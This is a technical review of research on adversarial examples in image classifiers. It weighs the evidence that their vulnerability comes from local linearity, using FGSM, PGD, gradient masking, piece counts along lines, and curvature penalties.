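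The two-unit network from the start, f(x) = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 1, is small enough to attack by hand. At x = (2, 0.2), both units are active, f is 1.6 and the label is class 1. The gradient of f is (1, 3), and the gradient of the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)) is about (−0.17, −0.50). Both components of the loss gradient are negative, so FGSM lowers both inputs by ε. With ε = 0.5, this gives (1.5, −0.3), where f is −0.4 and the label has flipped. The linear approximation gives exactly the same value, 1.6 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.4, because both units are still active.

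At x = (1, 0.5), where the pointwise robustness is 0.5, the gradient has the same signs, but FGSM cannot flip the label however large ε is. It lowers both inputs together, which no longer changes f once the first unit has switched off.

Recomputing the gradient along the way solves the problem. If ε is 0.6 and the attacker takes two steps of 0.3, the first step leads to (0.7, 0.2), where only the second unit is active and the gradient of f is (−1, 1). The second step therefore raises x₁ and lowers x₂, which gives (1, −0.1), where f = −0.1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used this kind of attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), for both testing and training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and brings the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. If a network were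 linear across the whole budget, PGD would do no better than FGSM.

### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several models trained on MNIST, with ε = 0.25. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes, so the model in the first row is linear.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
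| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Maxout, trained with random noise of ±ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The attack also worked on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.1, and it assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The preprocessed pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, FGSM changed the label of an example image with an ε of 0.007, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

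Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear explanation. It is evidence that the gradient at the original image is still useful for choosing a perturbation of size ε, but weaker evidence that the network is linear over that whole distance, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components and can succeed even if some of them are wrong.

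They also plotted all ten logits of a maxout network while moving a picture of a 4 along the FGSM direction, with ε varying from negative to positive values. The curves consisted of straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. The length of the pieces matters more than their straightness, because a maxout network is piecewise linear along every line by construction. The wide ranges of wrong labels are hard to reconcile with the earlier idea that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers among the reals. But the plot covers only one image and one direction, and later work measured linearity more systematically.

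Several other experiments were meant to rule out rival explanations. One explanation was that the errors come from accidental quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks should cancel out. An average of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds still misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted the average, and 87.9% when it targeted just one of the twelve. Another suggestion was that a generative model would resist the attack because it learns what digits look like, and not merely how to tell them apart. One such model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of perturbed ones. Generative models therefore do not always resist the attack, although others might do better than this one.

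Training on noise failed because random changes mostly cancel out in a dot product. Most noisy pictures are therefore little harder to classify than the originals, and some are easier.

### Why one example fools several models

Experiments in 2013 showed that a perturbation made for one network often causes another to misclassify. Under the linear explanation, this happens when the perturbation has a positive dot product with the second network's loss gradient and ε is large enough. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions, and those of two networks can easily overlap. If both networks computed extremely jagged functions instead, it would be odd for them to fail in the same places.

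Different models also tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier's weights change little from one sample of the data to another, so networks that resemble it would be vulnerable in the same directions and make the same mistakes.

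They tested the idea by making FGSM examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models, softmax regression and a strongly non-linear radial basis function (RBF) network. When the maxout network was wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that difference arises because the RBF network made fewer errors. The figures imply that it misclassified about 29% of these examples, compared with about 65% for softmax regression. On the examples that each shallow model and the maxout network both misclassified, softmax regression gave the same digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

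The high figure for softmax regression fits the hypothesis. The RBF network's figure is harder to explain, because a random choice among nine wrong digits would agree only about 11% of the time. The RBF network also agreed with softmax regression in 53.6% of their shared mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component. But some digits may just be easier to confuse than others, so that any reasonable classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. In that case, only the gap of 30 percentage points supports the linearity hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that their hypothesis explains a significant proportion of the mistakes that transfer, but not all of them.

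Mądry and colleagues later compared the loss gradients of networks with the same design but different initial weights. On MNIST, the two networks' gradients for the same image were somewhat correlated, while gradients for unrelated images were not. When they trained both networks on FGSM examples, the correlation weakened and transferred attacks succeeded less often, so shared gradient directions seem to matter for transfer. Besides approximate linearity, a possible explanation for these shared directions is that the data contain useful but fragile features. Montanari and Wu point out that such features don't by themselves rule out approximate linearity.

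### RBF networks and the cost of easy training

A linear unit responds more and more strongly as the input moves in one direction, without limit. An RBF unit responds only near a chosen centre μ. In its simplest form, the probability it gives to a class is

p = exp(−(x − μ)ᵀ B (x − μ)),

where B is a matrix that makes the exponent negative everywhere except at μ. The probability is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero in every direction.

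Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they are fooled. This helps a system that can decline to answer, but it does not keep the labels correct. FGSM is a less reliable test for a strongly curved model than for a nearly linear one, so a multi-step attack might have been more effective.

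RBF units generalise poorly because a digit that has moved a few pixels to the side can be far from every centre. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to overcome this with deeper networks of RBF and other quadratic units, but every version that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training digits. They concluded that ease of training is in tension with robustness, and hoped that better optimisation methods would remove this tension.

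The evidence for this tension came from failed attempts with the training methods of 2014, and later results show that new kinds of unit are not strictly necessary. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network on PGD examples, and it still classified 89.3% of MNIST digits correctly under their strongest attack at ε = 0.3. Its first layer had learned something close to what Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind. Only three of the 32 filters were in use, and each had a single non-zero weight, so together with the ReLU they worked as thresholds on individual pixels. The network resisted the attack by using the flat part of the ReLU. A unit that computes max(0, x − b) outputs zero for every pixel value x below b, so changes of up to ε have no effect on pixels darker than b − ε.

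MNIST is a poor guide to other datasets, though. Its pixels are nearly black or white, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) note in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding them to one or the other gives similar robustness without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, where this trick is not available, the best network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that their smallest networks gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well.

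### Confidence far from the data

A classifier built from linear pieces may also be most confident about inputs unlike its training data, because a linear score keeps growing with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their MNIST models on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression erred on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

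Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if no two classes of a ReLU network have the same slope in any linear region, then for almost every input x, the probability of some class at αx approaches 100% as α increases.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through x, whose points are αx for α ≥ 0. The network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. The ray therefore crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. In this region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the slope and aₖ a constant. Except in a negligible set of directions where two classes tie, one class has the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over each of the others grows linearly with α, so its probability under the softmax function,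 which converts logits into probabilities, tends to 100%.

In the two-unit network, moving out along the direction (1, 0.5) gives f = 2.5α − 1 once both units are active. If f is read as the difference between two logits, the confidence is 98% at α = 2 and 99.99% at α = 4. In the direction (−1, 0), neither unit is active, so f stays at 1 and the confidence stays at 73% no matter how far the input moves. Both classes have the same slope there, a case the theorem's condition excludes. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

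They also proved the opposite for RBF networks: far from all the training points, every class receives nearly the same probability.

Strictly, the theorem does not apply to images, because pixels must stay between 0 and 1 and the ray soon leaves that range. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of uniform noise by increasing values of α until the network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the MNIST network still had more than 95% confidence in 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network did in 99.9%.

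Training can suppress this overconfidence within the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about noise images, including the worst-case image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 of each one. The share of overconfident images fell to zero for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the median α rose to 3 × 10¹⁵, so the theorem's prediction still held, but only for extremely distant inputs.

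The theorem supports the view that linear units extrapolate with too much confidence. It does not show that small perturbations can change a label, because a network's output could be constant around every real picture and still become certain far away. The two problems do seem somewhat connected. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was never trained on adversarial examples of real pictures, yet its average confidence on them was 63%, compared with almost 100% for the ordinary network.

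### Training against a linear attack

The linear explanation does not imply that deep networks must be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent any function to any desired accuracy. Unlike a linear model, such a network can represent a function that is constant around every training picture and changes only in between. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, and ordinary training objectives don't require one.

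They therefore trained with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM examples, recomputing the FGSM examples as the weights changed. This adversarial training slightly reduced the error on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% for one maxout network and from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% for a larger one. The error on FGSM examples fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The new network's error was 19.6% on adversarial examples made for the old network, slightly higher than under direct attack. An attacker with full access to a network should be able to do at least as much damage as one working from a different network, so the result suggests that the new network's gradients were a poor guide to its weaknesses. This should have caused concern, but the gap was small, and Tramèr and colleagues cited it only later as an early hint of the problem.

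Their explanation is that a network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by becoming so curved near each picture that the gradient points the wrong way and FGSM produces weak perturbations. The second is called gradient masking, and a low training loss doesn't show which of the two has happened. They found gradient masking in an Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). That network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a variant of FGSM that moves the picture towards the least likely class.

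Under this attack with ε = 16/256, the network's error was 26.6%, not far above its 22.0% on clean pictures. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, keeping the total change within the same budget, the error rose to 64.8%. The network's average gradient was longer than that of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the network had not simply become flat around the pictures. Examples made for a different, undefended network gave it an error rate of about 36%, so an attacker without access to the network would have done better than one who used its gradients without the random step.

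Another warning sign is higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean photographs but between 86% and 89% of the FGSM versions. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. This effect, called label leaking, makes FGSM a poor test of a network trained on it.

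Mądry and colleagues showed how misleading the test can be. They trained the same large network in three ways on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, and measured its accuracy:

| Training | Clean pictures | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples looks almost invulnerable to FGSM but has no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that at smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is often linear enough that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

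*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting and found that stopping training in time can preserve some of the robustness. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a network during training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For about 22 epochs (passes through the training data), FGSM remained effective, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

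The network stopped being locally linear at the same moment its robustness disappeared. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. This cosine is 1 for a linear function, and it dropped sharply when the robustness was lost.

Starting from a random point, as *Fast is better than free* recommended, raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255 but did not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. At 10/255, accuracy under attack was zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. Plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under attack, nearly the same as the 45.6% with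 the random start.

These remedies have not eliminated the problem. *SORA* (2026) reviews many newer ones, including added noise, step sizes that adapt during training and penalties that encourage local linearity. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) finds FGSM more stable for fine-tuning existing networks than for training from scratch, where a perturbation budget of 7/255 can already make it unstable. With full fine-tuning, it still collapsed at 16/255. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern instead of the picture.

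To prevent this collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradients at points within the perturbation budget pointing in similar directions. With it, FGSM training worked at larger budgets and came closer to the results of PGD training. The networks that collapsed had become much less linear around the data and had no robustness left, and a penalty that made them more linear prevented the collapse. This complicates the linear explanation, because Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to gain robustness by becoming less linear. A network can be close to linear around a picture and still be robust there if its slope is small compared with its margin.

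## Are networks linear between an image and its adversarial example?

The collapse of FGSM training is awkward for an explanation that blames linearity, but "linear" can mean several things here. Someone who calls a network linear between an image and its adversarial example may be making any of three claims:

- **Same region:** both points lie in one linear region, so a single affine function gives the output at both.
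- **Steady gradient:** the line between them may cross many regions, but the input gradient changes little along the way.
- **One step:** an attack that uses only the gradient at the original image still finds an adversarial example.

For any given step, the same-region claim implies a steady gradient, because linear regions are convex and so contain the whole line between the image and its adversarial example. If the gradient is steady, the step works as long as it is large enough to overcome the margin. Neither converse holds, so evidence against the same-region claim is not necessarily evidence against the one-step claim.

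Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, worked out how steady the gradient has to be. Let f be the lead of one logit over another, and let α be the largest relative change in its gradient,

α = ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖,

over all changes δ no longer than the attacker's step. If the linear approximation predicts that a step along the gradient will change f by η, the true change differs from η by at most α|η|. This is because the true change is the average slope along the step times its length, and the slope never strays from its starting value by more than the fraction α.

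Suppose that f is 1, the gradient has length 2 and α is 0.5, so the gradient can change by up to half its length. The linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of 0.5. The attack may need a longer step than that, but a step slightly longer than 1 is certain to cross the boundary. Even with a much larger α, the attack may still succeed, because the components of the gradient at right angles to the step do not affect how f changes along it.

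### Three distance scales

How linear a network looks also depends on how far one moves. Bubeck and colleagues studied two-layer networks with random weights and d inputs, at inputs of length √d. The output and the length of its gradient are then both around 1, so the decision boundary is at a distance of around 1, which is only 1/√d of the input's length. They distinguish three scales:

- At the macroscopic scale, perturbations are about as long as the input itself, and the function may be very complicated.
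- At the mesoscopic scale, perturbations are much shorter than √d. Adversarial perturbations belong here, and Bubeck and colleagues proved that the gradient of their random networks hardly changes over such distances.
- At the microscopic scale, which matters only for ReLU networks, perturbations are much shorter than 1. The gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, however short the step, so the proof has to treat this scale separately.

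*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses "microscopic" slightly differently, to mean distances so short that no unit switches state and the network is exactly linear.

A rough calculation shows that the steady-gradient claim can hold fairly well even where the same-region claim fails badly. In a random network of this kind with 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has, and 10,000 ReLUs, a perturbation of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the weights switches each unit with a probability of about 0.6%. About 57 units switch, so the line from the original input to the perturbed one passes through some 58 linear regions. Yet the gradient changes by only about 11% of its length, because more than 99% of the units contribute exactly what they did before.

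Training changes the weights, though, so whether this picture fits real networks is a matter for measurement.

### Splitting a line into linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduces ExactLine, a method for computing a ReLU network's exact output along a straight line between two inputs. It returns the points where the network changes from one affine function to another.

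The method works through the network one layer at a time. An affine layer maps a straight line to a straight line and adds no breakpoints. At a ReLU layer, each unit's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so it can cross zero at most once. If the sum is q at one end and r at the other, it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along, and the method records a breakpoint if this fraction lies between 0 and 1. Each piece is still a straight line when it enters the next layer, so the method repeats the procedure on each piece. Within each final piece, no unit switches on or off, so the input gradient is constant.

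In the two-unit network from the start of this report, FGSM with ε = 0.6 moves the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.1). The first unit's sum, x₁ + x₂ − 1, falls from 0.5 to −0.7, crossing zero 42% of the way along, at (0.75, 0.25). The second unit's sum stays at 0.5. ExactLine therefore returns two pieces. On the first, f falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and on the second it stays at 0.5, which is why FGSM fails from this starting point. The gradient changes from (1, 3) to (−1, 1). The difference between them is 89% as long as the original gradient, and the new gradient has no component along the step.

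A layer of d units can cut each linear piece into at most d + 1 pieces, so a network with l such layers has at most about dˡ pieces on any line, far fewer than its 2^(dl) conceivable patterns of active units. In practice, most units never switch on or off along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the method often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

Real networks still have many pieces. Between an entirely black image and a CIFAR-10 test picture, three convolutional networks had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur also estimated the average gradient along these lines, which one method for explaining a network's decisions requires. With a well-chosen sampling rule, between 92 and 223 sample points usually brought the estimate within 5% of the exact answer, though they left out the lines that needed more than 1,000 points.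 Many neighbouring pieces must therefore have rather similar slopes, which makes the number of pieces a poor measure of how much a network bends.

### What lies between an image and its FGSM version

Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to test the linear explanation. They took it to assume that an image and its adversarial example share a linear region. They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified, and divided the number of linear pieces by the line's length to get a density. They did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. The table gives the ratio of the FGSM density to the random density.

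| Training | MNIST, median | MNIST, middle half of images | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, middle half of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99–1.76 | 1.78 | 1.60–2.02 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92–1.38 | 1.67 | 1.47–2.03 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 0.97–1.51 | 1.84 | 1.65–2.10 |

DiffAI is a training method that bounds the network's output over a whole neighbourhood of each picture and trains against the worst case within those bounds.

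The lines to the FGSM images crossed many pieces, so the same-region claim is false for these networks. The table only weakly supports Sotoudeh and Thakur's further conclusion that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions. An FGSM step moves the output many times further than a random step of the same size, as it does in a linear classifier. It probably moves the sums inside the network further too, so more of them cross zero. If the output moves many times further while the number of pieces rises by only 36% or 78%, there are fewer bends per unit of change in the output.

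Goodfellow and colleagues' argument does not require the two points to share a linear region. They wrote that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and their plots of the logits had visible corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the same-region assumption is stronger than necessary, so they also tested whether the gradient stays steady between the two points. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later linear piece and averaged the error, weighted by the length of the piece. The average error was above 250%, which they took as further evidence against the linear explanation.

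This figure would be strong evidence against linearity if it described the logits, but it may not. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. That gradient gets longer as the probability of the correct class falls, even if the logits are linear. Suppose a linear classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 98%. On the way to the decision boundary, its loss gradient becomes 25 times as long, and the average change along the path, measured as Sotoudeh and Thakur did, is about 765%. But no component of the gradient changes sign, and FGSM is the best possible attack. If they did compare loss gradients, a figure of 250% is little evidence against linearity. A few images with tiny starting gradients can also make an average of relative errors large.

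Melamed and colleagues measured the change α for two networks that other researchers had trained to be robust, one on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They moved from each test picture to the edge of the perturbation budget in 100 equal steps. The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. The gradient hardly changed when they moved in random directions. When they moved in the direction of the gradient, each step still changed it very little, but the changes added up, and the total was much larger for some pictures than for others.

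In the theory, α should shrink as the number of inputs grows. The average α was nearly the same for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images, although the ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many inputs. Melamed and colleagues read this as support for near-linearity, since α at least didn't grow. The comparison is weak because the two networks also differed in design, training data and budget.

They found better evidence by using linearity to plan an attack. In a linear classifier with several classes, the distance to the boundary with a rival class is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. If one rival has a logit 2 below the predicted class's and the gradient difference has length 1, the boundary is at a distance of 2. If another has a logit 5 below and the gradient difference has length 5, the boundary is at a distance of 1. An attacker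 should therefore aim for the second class, although its logit is lower.

MALT applies this formula to the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs a many-step attack on the nine that appear nearest. AutoAttack, the standard test, is a set of four attacks, and its targeted ones aim at the nine classes with the highest logits. On five robust ImageNet networks, MALT succeeded on every picture that AutoAttack did and a few more. On one network, accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack, a difference of three pictures in 5,000. Some of the extra successes were against classes that ranked 18th or 52nd by logit. MALT was also about five times as fast, but mainly because it omits most of AutoAttack's other attacks, so its speed doesn't show how linear the networks are.

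The gradient at the original image evidently carries useful information at adversarial distances, at least in robust networks. But MALT uses it only to choose a class, then recomputes the gradient up to 100 times to find the perturbation. Melamed and colleagues point out that many-step attacks succeed more often than FGSM, which shows that ordinary networks are not entirely linear at the mesoscopic scale.

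They also proved near-linearity for a simple kind of trained network. If the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, gradient descent never changes the part of the first layer's weights that is perpendicular to the subspace. That part keeps its random starting values, so the network remains nearly linear in the perpendicular directions. Earlier work had shown that adversarial perturbations exist in these directions. The proof covers two-layer networks with smooth units, not ReLUs.

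### Searching the image's own region

Sotoudeh and Thakur's result covers only the points that FGSM reaches, so some other adversarial example may still lie in the same linear region as the image. Bastani and colleagues had searched for such examples three years earlier.

Finding the nearest adversarial example exactly is intractable because the search must consider both the active and inactive states of every ReLU. Bastani and colleagues avoided this by fixing each unit in the state it has at the original image. The problem then becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints and can be solved efficiently with standard software. Their program minimises the largest change to any pixel. Its constraints describe the network's layers, keep every unit in its original state and require the class with the second-highest logit at the original image to have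 the highest logit at the perturbed image.

To make the search practical, their program first solves the problem without the inequalities. It then adds only the inequalities that the solution violates and solves again, repeating this until none are violated. For a digit classifier called LeNet, this reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

They compared the linear program with L-BFGS, a 2013 attack named after the optimisation method it uses. The budget was 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The table shows the adversarial frequency each method found for LeNet, before and after two rounds of further training on adversarial examples.

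| Network | Frequency according to L-BFGS | Frequency according to the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

L-BFGS can search anywhere, yet it found far fewer adversarial examples than a linear program restricted to a single region. Retraining the network on the L-BFGS examples reduced the frequency of adversarial examples by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but hardly at all when measured with the linear program. The network had learned to resist only L-BFGS, much as networks later trained on FGSM examples learned to resist only FGSM.

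A larger network for CIFAR-10 did much worse. It classified 91.3% of the test pictures correctly, but its adversarial frequency was 61.5%. The average distance among those failures was only 2.8 levels out of 255. After retraining, the frequency was still 59.6%, though the average distance rose to 3.9. All these frequencies are lower bounds, because the search covers only one region and one class.

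Adversarial examples in the image's own region are therefore common in at least some networks. This is consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's results, because the two studies examined different points. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget without accounting for units that are about to switch, while the linear program searches for a direction in which no unit switches.

Such directions must be unusual if the networks are at all alike. When a line from black to a mid-grey of 128 has 2,600 to 14,100 pieces, the average piece covers 0.01 to 0.05 of a level. A typical change of 2.8 levels would then cross roughly 60 to 300 pieces, yet the linear program found changes of this size that stayed within one piece. This comparison is rough because the networks were different and pieces may be longer or shorter near real pictures than on the line from black.

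Bastani and colleagues limited their search to one region, partly because they accepted that linearity causes adversarial examples. They found adversarial examples there, but a search limited in this way cannot show that most adversarial examples lie in such a region.

The most surprising result, reported in a remark, is that FGSM with the same budget of 20 fooled LeNet on only one of the 10,000 test digits and four of the 60,000 training digits. Inside a linear region, the predicted class's lead over the runner-up is an affine function. If some change of up to 20 levels per pixel reduces the lead to zero within that region, the tangent plane predicts that moving every pixel by 20 levels, according to the signs of the gradient, will reduce it at least as far. FGSM should therefore have succeeded on about 715 test digits.

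Part of the shortfall may arise because FGSM follows the gradient of the loss rather than that of the margin over one other class, and because limits on pixel values weaken some steps. The main reason, though, is probably that the FGSM step leaves the image's linear region and the slope then changes in a way that makes the step less effective. This result is the clearest evidence against the one-step claim, even though the network does have adversarial examples in the image's own region. The budget of 20 levels is 0.078 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the 0.25 with which FGSM worked well on maxout networks.

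### Making networks less linear

If excess linearity makes networks vulnerable, more nonlinear networks should be more robust. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) tested this idea in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They took inspiration from nerve cells, whose input branches behave partly like switches, so a cell can add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly.

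Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks to operate where their units are saturated, meaning that a unit's output does not change when its input changes slightly. They penalised each unit by how far its summed input was from the nearest flat part of its response. For a ReLU, the flat part is everything below zero, so the penalty is the unit's output. For a sigmoid, they penalised the slope of the curve. They gradually increased the weight of the penalty during training and did not train on any adversarial examples.

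On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the accuracies were as follows, with clean digits first and FGSM examples second.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6%, 0% | 98.1%, 0.4% | 99.35%, 5.62% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 92.3%, 81.7% | 92.3%, 91.0% | 99.32%, 83.83% |
| Saturating | 97.0%, 94.4% | 95.2%, 94.6% | 99.33%, 98.45% |

Gradient masking could also produce these figures, so they are weaker evidence for the linear explanation than they appear. FGSM uses the signs of the loss gradient, and a saturated unit passes back almost no gradient.

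A network's computed loss gradient can even vanish without any change in its robustness. Suppose one class leads the others by 2 logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no predicted label, so every adversarial example stays the same. But the lead grows to 200, and the probability of each wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ as zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and accuracy under attack equals accuracy on clean images.

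Nayebi and Ganguli's networks were at risk of this, because the penalty drove the weights and the sums inside the network to extreme values. Nayebi and Ganguli also found that the internal representations of different digits were much further apart than in ordinary networks, and suggested that a perturbation would therefore have to be larger to move one digit's representation to another's. But multiplying all the internal values by a constant greater than 1 also moves the representations apart, without making any picture harder to attack.

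They reported that their networks also resisted iterative attacks, including some that use second derivatives, but those attacks depend on derivatives too and can fail for the same reason. High accuracy under FGSM doesn't establish that saturation made these networks robust. Stronger evidence would be high accuracy under an attack on the logits instead of the probabilities, on adversarial examples made for an ordinary network, or under an attack that needs no gradients.

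Flat responses can help, as they did in the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which thresholds single pixels. The network resisted attacks that took many steps and examples made for other networks, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for its resistance.

### Making networks more linear

The opposite remedy has better support. Suppose that the lead f of the predicted class is m at some image, that its gradient there has length s, and that the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance. L measures curvature and is zero for a linear function. A perturbation of length r can then lower f by at most

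sr + ½Lr²,

because the slope starts at s and can grow to at most s + Lr. Setting this equal to m gives a distance within which the label cannot change:

r = (√(s² + 2Lm) − s) / L.

With m = 1 and s = 1, this distance is 1 if the function is linear, 0.5 if L is 4 and 0.33 if L is 12. For a given margin and slope, a network with less curvature has a larger guaranteed distance. A small gradient at the image is no substitute for low curvature. If s is 0.1 and L is 20, the linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of 10, but the guaranteed distance is only 0.31. Such a network looks robust when tested with FGSM but may not be, which is the danger of gradient masking.

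(For ReLU networks the formula is only a guide, since their gradient jumps and no finite L covers all distances.)

This is the reasoning behind penalties on curvature, which encourage the gradient to stay the same around each training picture. A network that is flat at the picture and steep just beside it could satisfy a penalty on the gradient's length alone. Melamed and colleagues cite several studies from 2018 to 2020 that found classifiers were more robust when training constrained them to be locally linear. The GradAlign penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, which kept FGSM training from collapsing, is consistent with these findings.

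Sotoudeh and Thakur's piece counts support the same conclusion, although less clearly than their summary suggests. They report up to five times fewer pieces in robustly trained networks. That figure comes from DiffAI training on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network had a median of 3.4 times as many pieces along FGSM lines as the DiffAI network, and about 5 times as many for the top quarter of images. On MNIST the median was 3.1. Networks trained with PGD differed much less from ordinary ones. The ordinary network had 1.5 times as many pieces as the PGD network on CIFAR-10, but only 0.9 times as many on MNIST, where the PGD network had more.

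DiffAI probably reduces the number of pieces for a more direct reason. The bounds it computes are tightest where no unit switches, so training against them favors units that stay in one state. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both. The GradAlign results are more informative on this point because the researchers deliberately changed the network's linearity, and its robustness changed with it.

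### How far one step gets

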